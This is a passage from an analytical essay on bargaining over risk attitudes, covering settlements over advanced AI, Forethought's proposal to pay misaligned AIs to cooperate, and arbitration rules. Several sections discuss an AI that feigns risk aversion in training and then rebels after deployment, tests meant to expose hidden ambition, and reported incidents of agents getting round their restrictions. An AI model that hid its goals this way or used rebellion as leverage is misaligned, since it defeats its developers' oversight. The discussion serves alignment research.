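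Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a much larger competition in 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Dominance resembles the stubborn pose more than the mad one, since an agent can push hard and still be predictable. The agents were also negotiating ordinary deals, so the worst a failed threat could do to either side was lose them the deal.

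## Who could gain by feigning in a settlement over advanced AI?

A settlement over advanced AI would involve governments and the companies that build the systems, and some writers would include the systems themselves. Each kind of party could feign something different, and different evidence would expose the pretense.

### What governments and companies have said about pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't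 necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He also signed a voluntary accord that day with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

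None of these statements shows that anyone is feigning. Amodei and Altman came close to admitting that they fear the race, and such an admission would weaken their bargaining position under the Nash solution. A company might still call for a slowdown for selfish reasons, such as keeping its lead, but a sincere company would say the same thing.

What a company gives up is better evidence. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training and some other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This was a sacrifice, but OpenAI may have had little choice after incidents in which its agents had got round their restrictions. Anthropic had loosened a commitment in February by dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals can infer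 that Anthropic is unlikely to stop alone. Meta advertised that it had held back a model, which a company that wanted to seem reckless would be unlikely to do.

Trump's refusal is harder to read, because a government could refuse to slow down for several reasons.

| Why a government might refuse | What should change its answer |
|---|---|
| It doubts that the race is dangerous | A serious accident |
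| It expects to win | Signs that its rival is catching up |
| It doesn't trust its rival to slow down too | Inspections on both sides |
| It is holding out for better terms | A larger share |

Only the last of these is a bargaining stance. Trump has talked openly about using unpredictability as a tactic, which is a reason to suspect such a stance here, but his remarks were general and weren't a response to a specific offer. A concrete offer with inspections would be a better test. If he refused it but accepted the same inspections with a larger share, that would suggest he had been holding out for more.

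A rival can also mistake confidence for a willingness to take risks. In the earlier example of a race between two great powers, a power with logarithmic utility that put its chance of winning at about 92 per cent would insist on as much as a risk-neutral power with even odds. A government that wants better terms may therefore gain more by exaggerating its lead than its willingness to take risks, since a rival can't easily check claims about secret models.

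Companies probably find it harder than governments do to keep up a pretense, because they have to explain themselves to investors, insurers and staff. A company that claimed not to fear a catastrophe while buying insurance against one would reveal that it was pretending.

### What it would cost to buy off an AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider AI systems that training leaves misaligned, with goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize control, so they propose paying it to cooperate, which would give it something to lose.

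How much an AI must be offered to settle depends on its attitude to risk. The paperclip-maximising AI described earlier wants more than half the universe in exchange for its even chance of seizing it all, even if it fully trusts the offer. If it thinks it has only a 51 per cent chance of receiving its share, it must be offered about 98 per cent.

Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that they accept and refuse the same gambles however rich they are. Such an AI's utility from a wealth of w dollars is

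u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α measures how risk-averse it is. Utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. In the main example α is 0.01, so $100 gives a utility of 0.63 and $800 gives 0.9997. Owning the universe is worth hardly more to this AI than owning $800.

Suppose that a rebellion succeeds with probability q and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Success has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth q. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive x dollars with probability p, which is worth p(1 − e^(−αx)). It prefers to cooperate when

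x > (1/α) ln[p / (p − q)].

With α at 0.01, q at 50 per cent and p at 51 per cent, the right-hand side is 100 times the natural logarithm of 51, or about 393, so an offer of $394 is enough. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of trust and for a much less risk-averse AI, keeping the chance of a successful rebellion at 50 per cent.

| AI's estimate of the chance of payment | Risk-neutral AI needs | AI with α = 0.000001 needs | AI with α = 0.01 needs |
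|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $3.9 million | $393 |
| 60% | 83% | $1.8 million | $179 |
| 90% | 56% | $811,000 | $81 |
| 99% | 51% | $703,000 | $70 |

These are one-off values. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought doesn't recommend making AIs as risk-averse as possible, because an extremely cautious AI would rather take a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

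The formula has no solution when p is no greater than q. An AI that is more confident of winning a rebellion than of receiving its payment will rebel no matter what it is offered. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their real goals or do safety research in return for payment.

### Claiming a larger appetite

Judging by the numbers in the table, an AI may have a reason to exaggerate its appetite for risk. If an AI with α = 0.01 passed for the less cautious AI in the table, its developer would think the AI needed 10,000 times as much money to cooperate.

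But the AI would hardly benefit from most of that money. Suppose it puts the chance of payment at 90 per cent. An offer of $81 gives it an expected utility of 0.5, the same as rebelling. An offer of $811 raises that to almost 0.9, and an offer of $811,000 adds almost nothing more. Forethought advises paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum anyway, partly in case developers misjudge how risk-averse the AI is. Following this advice would cost a developer very little and leave a very cautious AI with almost nothing to gain from feigning risk neutrality.

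An AI whose utility levels off more slowly has more to gain from feigning, but it can also ask for too much. If it convinced its developer that it was risk-neutral, the developer would conclude that no affordable payment could keep it from rebelling, and would probably shut it down or retrain it instead of making a deal.

### Hiding the appetite

Feigning risk aversion is more dangerous than feigning risk neutrality, and Forethought discusses it. Some AIs might be ambitious, meaning that they assign high utility to large quantities of resources. If an ambitious AI understood that it was in training and that its developers were trying to make it risk-averse, it would have a reason to choose cautiously until they deployed it and then rebel. The deception could succeed because the developers want to believe that the AI is risk-averse.

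Forethought gives two main reasons why such an AI might be unlikely to emerge. First, risk aversion seems quick to learn, so developers might instil it before the AI understood enough to deceive them. One team gave GPT-4o cautious preferences with only 32 training examples. Second, risk aversion is a broad target. An AI that wants paperclips is tolerable if it wants them in a risk-averse way, whereas an AI meant to follow instructions has to acquire exactly the right goal. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that these arguments are speculative. The GPT-4o example shows only that the behaviour is easy to produce, and an AI that was pretending would behave the same way.

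One critic pointed out that developers might accidentally encourage this deception. A company that caught a model taking payments to reveal its misalignment might be afraid to release it and keep retraining until its models stopped taking deals. That would remove the models that honestly reveal their misalignment and could leave those with more worrying motives.

An AI that made cautious choices throughout training to seem safe couldn't easily convince its developers later that it wanted half the universe.

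### Lotteries and gifts

Forethought proposes offering AIs choices with real stakes, such as $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10. The developers would reward the choice that fits the risk attitude they want, run the lottery and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to some vetting. The main purpose is training, but the record of choices would also be evidence of the AI's attitude to risk.

These choices would be weak evidence, like the small gambles that B could accept for show, because a risk-neutral AI that takes the $4 loses only $1 on average. The developers could make the pretence expensive only by offering prizes comparable to what the AI hopes to seize, which would be unaffordable and unsafe.

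Unlike Nixon's opponents, developers can put the same AI through thousands of situations, some of which look like real opportunities to rebel, without telling it which are tests. An AI that is hiding its ambitions has to behave well in every one to stay hidden. Forethought expects AIs to notice this and so be less confident that a rebellion would succeed.

A gift is another possible test. A tester gives the AI $1,000, promises not to punish it whatever it does with the money, and instructs it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned but very risk-averse AI would spend the money on its own goals instead, because $1,000 is worth nearly as much to it as anything could be. Disobedience would therefore be evidence of misalignment.

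An AI that obeys may be aligned, or it may be ambitious and think $1,000 is not worth risking its chance of taking over. The gift would therefore expose the misaligned AIs that are easiest to buy off but miss the most dangerous ones.

### How cautious are present models?

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the certainty equivalents of nine models using hypothetical choices. In one test, a model chose between a fixed number of tokens, worth nothing outside the test, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose whichever option is larger. If so, these models are neither revealing nor feigning an attitude toward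 risk.

The leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. As the average payoff of a gamble increased from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to valuing the gamble at about 8 per cent below its average payoff. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10 per cent below to 24 per cent below. Two smaller open models barely changed. For the leading models, choices in small bets are therefore a poor guide to choices in large ones, as they are for people.

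In one scenario about the AI's own power, the model could make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash, offered 34 for sure, calculated that the gamble would average 45 and took it. Claude Opus 5 turned down the gamble even when the sure option was only 14, writing that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. A sincere AI would write this, but so would one hiding its ambitions, and the test cannot distinguish them. Nothing in the results suggests that Opus 5 was pretending, though its answers changed more than those of the other leading models when Mikaelson and colleagues altered details such as how they presented the options.

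Training for good behaviour may unintentionally produce some of this caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A model's caution also depends on whom it is choosing for. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were both more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own, so an AI negotiating for a government might show a different attitude to risk from one negotiating for itself.

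### Does caution learned on small gambles carry over to large ones?

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose cautiously between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in about 2 per cent of these cases. After training, it did so in about 70 per cent with the two best methods and 39 per cent with the worst.

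That is a large improvement, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A safeguard that fails in nearly a third of cases would be of little use against an AI that needs to succeed only once. The prizes were also imaginary, and models this small probably had no plans to conceal, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable, ambitious AI would behave given a real chance to rebel.

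How developers train the trait also matters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as though they were always given it. They then tested the models on questions in new formats, for example with the choice hidden inside a longer task or with words such as "likely" in place of numerical probabilities. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better.

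Some of the models trained on the original format had apparently learned little more than how to answer that kind of question. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and asked them to divide a budget freely, these models often put all of it into the gamble. A record of cautious answers to one kind of question can therefore be misleading even when no one is pretending. Thornley is an author of both training studies, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in the proposal would be valuable.

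### Objections to making AIs cautious

Some critics doubt that developers should want risk-averse AIs. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover early, when it was likely to fail, and alert everyone to the danger, while a risk-averse AI might wait until it was strong enough to win. Defenders reply that an AI would make an early attempt only if it had some real chance of success, so relying on such attempts means risking a successful takeover. They add that people might dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. The second reply is weaker, because a failed takeover would surely persuade more people than a confession that a developer had paid for. The critic who pressed the objection hardest still leaned towards preferring risk-averse AIs.

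Another worry is that a misaligned AI that avoided every risk might also avoid revealing itself for money, in case the offer was a trick. Developers would then avoid a rebellion but get no deal, and they might mistake the AI's silence for good behaviour. Forethought proposes building a record of keeping promises to AIs, which is affordable because the payments are small. But developers and users also make fake offers to AIs, and developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it has reason to doubt even a genuine record.

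Critics also object that payment buys only work that the buyer can check, and safety research is hard to check. An AI could hand over research that looked sound but prepared the way for a takeover. Forethought suggests promising the money for later, once people can judge the work. It calculates that an offer of $394 today would have to rise to about $633 for payment in five years, assuming the AI discounts the future at only 10 per cent a year. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse, and all four also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, so the training that makes an AI cheap to pay may also make it less willing to wait.

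## Which rules of division leave nothing to gain from a pose?

A pose pays only if the division depends on what others believe about the party striking it. The Nash solution depends on attitudes to risk, so B could raise its share from 38.5 to 50 by passing for risk-neutral. The same test applies to any other rule: can a party raise its share by changing only what others believe about its attitude to risk? (The arithmetic for A, B and C is again illustrative and comes from no source.)

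### Fixed shares and shares that follow the odds

The simplest rule gives each party half. The contest in the running example gives each side 40 on average, so any risk-neutral or risk-averse party prefers a certain 50. B can't gain by misrepresenting its attitude to risk, because the split doesn't depend on it. Only a party that likes risk a good deal, such as C, which needs about 57, would refuse.

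Two parties who both feign risk neutrality also get half each under the Nash solution, so they lose nothing by adopting an equal split from the start. If they are dividing a single good, an equal split uses all of it, so no other division into guaranteed shares can be better for both.

Equal shares work less well when one side is more likely to win. If A would win the contest 70 per cent of the time, it would get 56 on average by fighting, so a risk-neutral A would rather fight than take 50. Dividing the stake according to each side's chance of winning solves this problem by giving A 70 and B 30. Fighting would give them only 56 and 24 on average, because it destroys a fifth of the stake. Again, neither refuses unless it likes risk. A slightly different rule gives each party its average result from the contest and splits the 20 units saved by not fighting. The table shows A's share under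 each rule, assuming that A is risk-neutral.

| A's chance of winning | Contest pays A on average | Equal shares | Savings split evenly | Shares equal to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 56 | 50 (A refuses) | 66 | 70 |
| 90% | 72 | 50 (A refuses) | 82 | 90 |

If each party's share equals its odds of winning, parties have a reason to overstate their strength instead of their appetite for risk. Every percentage point that A adds to its apparent chance of winning gains it one unit. B can limit this by refusing its share. If A passed for an 80 per cent favourite, B would be due only 20 units. A risk-neutral B that knew its real chance was 30 per cent would refuse, because it values the contest at 24. But a B with square-root utility values the contest at only about 7 and would accept. A cautious party is therefore easier to exploit by exaggeration, so B may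 still want to seem risk-neutral to deter A from trying.

Honest disagreement about the odds does less harm. If A believes it would win 80 per cent of the time and B believes it would win 40 per cent of the time, they can't both be right, but A would still settle for 64 units and B for 32. Two risk-neutral parties can find an acceptable division as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 per cent.

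Odds-based shares also reward a party for building up its strength before the division. Suppose each side can spend 5 units to raise its chance of winning by 10 points. If only one side does so, it gains, but if both do, the odds stay even and they have wasted 10 units between them. The parties could avoid this by using the odds from some past date, though they would have to agree on what those odds were.

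When a settlement covers several goods, the parties may want a rule that responds to their tastes but not to their attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could accept only straight-line utility functions, in which each further unit of a good is worth as much as the last. The parties could still misstate how much they value land relative to oil, but they could not claim a particular attitude to risk. The method is less reliable for goods that all the parties share, such as a joint inspection agency. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, two parties decide how much of a shared good to pay for, and neither wants to change its declaration, although a different arrangement would be better for both. The problem disappears if each party would rather have some of every good than go without any one of them.

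### Letting a party choose its own terms

A rule that ignores attitudes to risk misses an opportunity when the parties' attitudes really differ. A risk-neutral party can take on a gamble that a cautious party would give something up to avoid, as Annie did for Bob. A can use this difference by offering B a choice between a certain 25 units and a 41 per cent chance of all 100. The table shows what each option would be worth to four kinds of party that B might be.

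| Attitude to risk | Utility of x units | Contest | Certain 25 | 41% chance of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (the real B) | √x | 20 | 25 | 17 | Certain 25 |
| Mildly risk-averse | x^0.75 | 32 | 25 | 30 | Contest |
| Risk-neutral | x | 40 | 25 | 41 | Lottery |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 57 | 25 | 64 | Lottery |

The real B does best by taking the certain 25. To keep posing as risk-neutral, it would have to choose the lottery, which is worth only 17 to it.

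If A is risk-neutral, it also does better with this menu than with a single offer. In the earlier example, where A thought there was a 60 per cent chance that B was pretending to be risk-neutral, A's best single offer was worth about 64 units to it. The menu is worth about 69, because A keeps 75 if B is pretending and 59 on average if B is truly risk-neutral.

The mildly risk-averse party prefers the contest to both options on this menu. A can prevent this by raising the lottery's chance to 50 per cent, because anyone who wants more would prefer an even chance of 100 to the contest's even chance of 80, whatever their attitude to risk. The certain amount must then rise to just over 25 to keep the real B from choosing the lottery. A's average falls to about 65, but no type of B would choose the contest.

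Two contenders could agree to split the stake equally unless either insists on tossing a coin for all of it. Even C would accept this rule, since the toss is worth about 71 to it. But A, which values half the stake and the toss equally, can threaten to insist on the toss unless B settles for 30. B would agree, because the toss is worth only 25 to it. B could defeat the threat by passing for risk-neutral, so the rule leaves nothing to gain from a pose only if the parties can't renegotiate it.

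The lottery also exposes A to risk. When B takes a 41 per cent chance of everything, A is left with a 59 per cent chance, which a risk-neutral A values at 59 but an A with square-root utility values at only about 35. Such an A would do better to offer B a certain 40 instead of the menu. Splitting the lottery into a hundred independent draws for one unit each would reduce the risk for A, but also for B. A risk-averse B would then value the draws at almost 41, choose them over the certain 25, and so profit from the pose again. The menu also stops working if B can sell its lottery ticket to a risk-neutral outsider. Such a sale is unlikely when the prize is a large part of the world's future wealth, because nobody outside the contest could afford the ticket.

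A party that really is more willing to take risks still does better under a menu. The risk-neutral party gets 41 units on average and the cautious one gets 25. B can't gain this advantage by sending a risk-neutral agent to choose for it, as Schelling's threateners might, because B would still own the resulting gamble, which is worth 17 to it.

### Could contenders raffle control of advanced AI?

A raffle is harder to enforce than a division into certain shares. Both sides prefer it to the contest before the draw, but afterward the loser has nothing, while the contest is still worth 40 to A or 20 to B. The loser would therefore gain by fighting before the winner can turn its prize into a decisive lead. If no one can enforce the result, and either side might be risk-neutral, each must keep at least 40 units whatever the draw, which leaves only 20 to raffle. A menu built on such a small raffle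 would hardly separate real risk neutrality from feigned risk neutrality, because B values an even chance of 40 or 60 at about 49.5 and a risk-neutral party values it at 50.

Sole ownership also makes later trades harder. Suppose the contenders own shares in a single asset, and each later learns privately how much the whole asset is worth to it. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer for two owners whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range. If neither owns more than about 79 per cent, some voluntary procedure without a subsidy always gives the asset to whoever values it more, but no such procedure exists if one of them owns everything. A sole owner can only be a seller, so it overstates the asset's value. A part owner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, and overstating the value helps a seller but hurts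 a buyer. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that a lottery is an inefficient way to allocate an asset even when the winner may resell it.

### Handing the division to an arbitrator

An arbitrator can divide a stake according to what seems fair or lawful, without considering either side's attitude toward risk. In conventional arbitration, both sides make offers and the arbitrator may impose any award. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers, which gives each side a reason to make a moderate one. Major League Baseball settles salary disputes this way. Australia made final-offer arbitration the default for disputes between digital platforms and news outlets in 2021, and the head of its competition regulator said the method's main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated opening demands.

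Caution can even help at the hearing. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer, so the arbitrator is more likely to choose it. New Jersey used final-offer arbitration for wage disputes between local governments and their police and fire unions until 1996. Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025), in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, studied 586 of these cases and found that the unions won 63 per cent. They estimated that the unions were risk-averse and treated the employers as risk-neutral. In their simulations, unions as risk-averse as estimated got an average raise of 7.57 per cent, while risk-neutral unions got 7.36 per cent.

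Models differ on how the other side responds to a party's risk aversion. In *Final-Offer Arbitration*, when one party becomes more risk-averse, both sides' offers become less favourable to it. In the simulations by Kong and colleagues, the employer offers a risk-averse union 6.36 per cent and a risk-neutral one 6.00 per cent.

The pose regains its value in the talks before the hearing, because arbitration is each side's fallback there. Kong and colleagues calculate that a cautious union values going to arbitration as much as a certain raise of 6.56 per cent, because it dislikes the gamble between two offers. A risk-neutral union values it as much as a raise of 7.36 per cent, so a union that passes for risk-neutral can hold out for more. Farber found that settlements reached under the threat of final-offer arbitration are skewed against the more risk-averse party, and Crawford (1982), in *Compulsory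 Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements*, found the same for both kinds of arbitration. Most cases may never reach a hearing. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* reports that baseball players and clubs settle more than 80 per cent of the salary disputes that could go to arbitration, and attributes this to risk aversion on at least one side.

Still, arbitration makes the pose less valuable, because an award is usually a milder gamble than a contest. Suppose the arbitrator's view of B's fair share is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70 units, and the arbitrator chooses whichever offer is closer to it. A does best to offer B 30, and B does best to ask for about 66. B wins about 54 per cent of the time and gets almost 50 units on average, but because it is risk-averse, it values the hearing at about 48. By passing for risk-neutral in the talks beforehand,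 B could gain at most about 2 units, compared with 11.5 when the fallback is a contest.

A more predictable arbitrator would leave less to gain from the pose but might also lead to more hearings. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, negotiators who faced conventional arbitration reached agreement more often when the award was harder to predict. Disputes were also less common when there was no arbitrator and failing to agree left negotiators with nothing.

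It is unclear whether conventional or final-offer arbitration is better. Kong and colleagues compared the two using 119 New Jersey cases from after 1996, when conventional arbitration became the default. The sides' offers were 2.5 percentage points apart on average, against 0.9 points in simulations of the same cases under final-offer rules. So final-offer arbitration discourages exaggeration, and they estimate that it gives the arbitrator information more than twice as precise. But the arbitrator then has to pick one of two offers that may both be wrong. By their estimate, conventional awards missed the ideal raise by 0.19 points on average, against 0.35 for final-offer awards. A theoretical model by Armstrong favours final-offer arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that a line of earlier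 experiments found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration.

New Jersey's system works because the law makes the award binding and forbids police and firefighters to strike. No arbitrator could bind two rival governments in this way. In the illustration, if B wins the hearing, A gets about 34 units and would prefer the contest, which is worth 40 to it.

### Paying for honest claims

Another kind of rule makes honesty the best policy by adding outside money to the settlement. Suppose A and B each state the smallest share they would accept. If the two claims add up to no more than 100, they settle, and each party receives 100 minus the *other* party's claim. If both are honest, A claims 40 and B claims 20, so A gets 80 and B gets 60. If B claimed 40 instead, B would still get 60 and A would get less. If B claimed more than 60, they would not settle, and B would be worse off. B's claim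 affects whether they settle but not how much B receives if they do, so honesty is B's best policy whatever A claims.

The two shares, 80 and 60, add up to 140, which is 40 more than the parties have to divide. Avoiding the contest saves only 40 units, but each party must receive all 40 for both to be honest, so an outsider has to supply another 40. Ausubel and colleagues use this kind of payment scheme, known as a Groves mechanism, to show why bargaining is so often inefficient.

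People may not respond to the incentive even when someone does pay. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports a test of a bonus procedure that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour had devised on the same principle. Forty students played 50 rounds as buyers or sellers of an imaginary object, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Each student knew privately what the object was worth to them. The buyer and seller made sealed offers and traded if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. With the bonus, a buyer who traded earned the object's value to them minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus the object's value to them. The instructions gave these formulas and explained that a student's own offer affected only whether they traded.

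Many students still exaggerated with the bonus and the clearer instructions. Buyers understated their values by more than five units in 45 per cent of their offers, and sellers overstated theirs in 41 per cent, down from 68 and 81 per cent in an earlier experiment without a bonus. The students made 89 per cent of the trades that would have benefited both sides. Five of the 20 sellers asked for so much that they lost a good deal of money.

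Parco and Murphy suspect that people have a deep-seated habit of misrepresenting their values when they bargain. Confusion probably explains part of the result, because students became more honest with practice, both in this experiment and in an earlier one. The earlier experiment offered the same bonus with a more complicated explanation, and it produced fewer trades (80 per cent of the worthwhile ones). A government might adapt faster than the students did, since it could hire advisers to do the arithmetic, but its negotiators would also have more experience of bargains in which exaggeration helps.

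The bonus also encourages collusion. If the buyer always offers the maximum and the seller always asks for nothing, they trade every time and the outsider pays both a large bonus. Three sellers repeatedly asked for less than the object was worth to them, which looks like an attempt to start such an arrangement. Two governments dividing most of the world's future resources would also be tempted to collude, and it is unclear who could pay them the bonus.

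### When can the parties do without an outsider?

If the parties both know that some division suits them both, they need no outsider, because they can adopt that division without reporting anything. Ausubel and colleagues add that a fixed price also works if the parties are unsure only about each other's patience, so a fixed division leaves nothing to gain from feigning patience either.

If the parties aren't sure that an acceptable division exists, then by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem even the best unsubsidised procedure misses some deals. Suppose two risk-neutral parties are dividing 100 units, and each one's minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the best possible procedure, they settle only if their true minimums add up to less than 75. In one such procedure, both state a claim at the same time, and each asks for 25 units plus two thirds of its minimum,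 so a party that needs 30 claims 45. If the claims total no more than 100, the parties split whatever is left over.

With these numbers, about 22 per cent of the time the parties walk away from a deal that would have benefited both. Their claims then reveal that a deal was possible, so they will want to try again. But if they expect a second chance, they have more reason to exaggerate the first time. Ausubel and colleagues note that the procedure works only if the parties can commit to walking away. The loss shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but a race between two superpowers has very little of that competition.

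In the running example, both sides know the odds, and anyone who doesn't like risk prefers equal shares to the contest, so the theorem is no obstacle. It becomes one if each side has private information about its own strength, such as how well a secret model performs. Each side may then doubt whether any division exists that both would accept, and neither can find out without giving the other a reason to lie.

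### The contender that expects to win

A rule that disregards attitudes to risk must still take account of strength, because a strong enough party will fight rather than accept a small share. In the running example, if A has a 90 per cent chance of winning the contest, it expects 72 units from fighting. Even with square-root utility, A would value that chance as much as a certain 65 units or so, and would therefore refuse an equal share of 50. A risk-neutral party refuses equal shares once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 per cent, and a party with square-root utility does so above 79 per cent.

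Equal shares are more robust when the stake is very large and the contenders are risk-averse. In Forethought's scenario of a race between great powers, a power with logarithmic utility would accept half the total unless its chance of winning was above about 92 per cent.

A strong power could still pose as risk-neutral while the parties were deciding which rule to adopt. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, a power with logarithmic utility would accept as little as about 16 per cent of the total instead of racing, while a risk-neutral one would need 80 per cent. By posing as risk-neutral, the cautious power could reject equal shares and press for shares that match the odds. At even odds, the race is worth only about half the total even to a risk-neutral power, so claiming to be risk-neutral gives no reason to turn down half. The parties therefore leave much less room for the pose if they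 choose their rule while the race is still close than if they wait until one of them is ahead.

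## How can a party resist a pose without causing a breakdown?

Suppose A and B have not agreed on a rule of division, and B asks for half the stake because, it says, it is risk-neutral. If A always gives in to such claims, every cautious opponent will make them. If A always holds out for the 61.5 units it would get from an honest, risk-averse B, it will end up in the contest whenever the claim is true, although both parties would then have preferred an even split. (The arithmetic for A and B is again illustrative and comes from no source.)

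### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races was to accept an unfair demand most of the time but not always. The same rule can make a pose unprofitable. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes his explanation from an online novel, where two children have 12 sweets. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

A fair split is 6 sweets each. If the proposer tries to keep 7, the other child should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so the unfair proposal earns no more than a fair one. In general, if the proposer's fair share is F and it tries to keep a larger amount x, the responder should accept with a probability just below F/x.

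| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder expects | Sweets wasted on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Always | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 86% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 75% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 67% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 55% | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The proposer expects just under 6 in every row after the first. Yudkowsky also lowers the odds of acceptance a little more for greedier proposals, so they earn slightly less. A child who refused everything below 6 would deter unfair offers too, but would get nothing if one came anyway, perhaps through an honest mistake.

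*Probabilistic Negotiation* also reports a real use of the idea. Before a pay review, an employee at a financial technology company told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating. The chance would fall to 90 per cent after an average rating, 70 per cent after a poor one and 50 per cent if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss might have given the same rating anyway, and one commenter warned that in most workplaces the employee would have lost the boss's trust.

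Other commenters objected that an over-optimistic proposer may make a low offer and hope for a lucky roll, and that the rule can't deter a proposer who locked in an offer before hearing of it. Against that proposer, the responder gives up, on average, a seventh of its 5 sweets for nothing. But exempting proposers who had already committed would encourage others to hurry to commit, as in commitment races. This argument assumes that someone chose the demand with the likely response in mind, so it gives no reason to refuse a poor harvest.

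In the running example, refusing B's demand leads to the contest, so how often A should accept depends on what B would get there. A cautious B values a two-thirds chance of 50 units, with the contest otherwise, almost exactly as much as a certain 38.5. A should therefore accept the demand for 50 slightly less than two thirds of the time, so that a cautious B does better by being honest and taking 38.5. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is cautious, and B knows A's rule, A can expect about 56 units. It would get 50 by always giving in, and could expect about 53 by always refusing to go above 38.5.

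Only a B that is telling the truth about being risk-neutral ends up in a contest. It demands 50 despite the risk, gets it two times in three, and otherwise has to fight. Like the menu of certain and risky shares in the previous section, the rule works because a cautious party minds the gamble more than the risk-neutral party it would be imitating.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

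Yudkowsky's earlier post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 12 each if they cooperate in all four rounds and 8 each if they never do. If one agent proposes a deal that gives itself 14 and the other 9, Yudkowsky argues that the second agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because an agent known to accept such deals will receive no better ones. But the second agent can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the proposer 11, because the proposer would have got 12 by being fair. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

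This approach allows for honest disagreement, but it sometimes leads to breakdown. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A thinks an even split is fair, while B sincerely thinks it deserves 60. If B proposes to take 60, A accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so the parties lose about 17 units on average.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher (not the arbitration theorist of the previous section), suggested in the comments that each party should get what the *other* party thinks is its fair share. A would then get 40 and B 50, wasting only 10. Neither could gain by inflating its idea of fairness, because that idea affects only what the other side gets. Another commenter replied that each party could then threaten to cut the other's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, a party that insists on a more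 selfish idea of fairness also loses.

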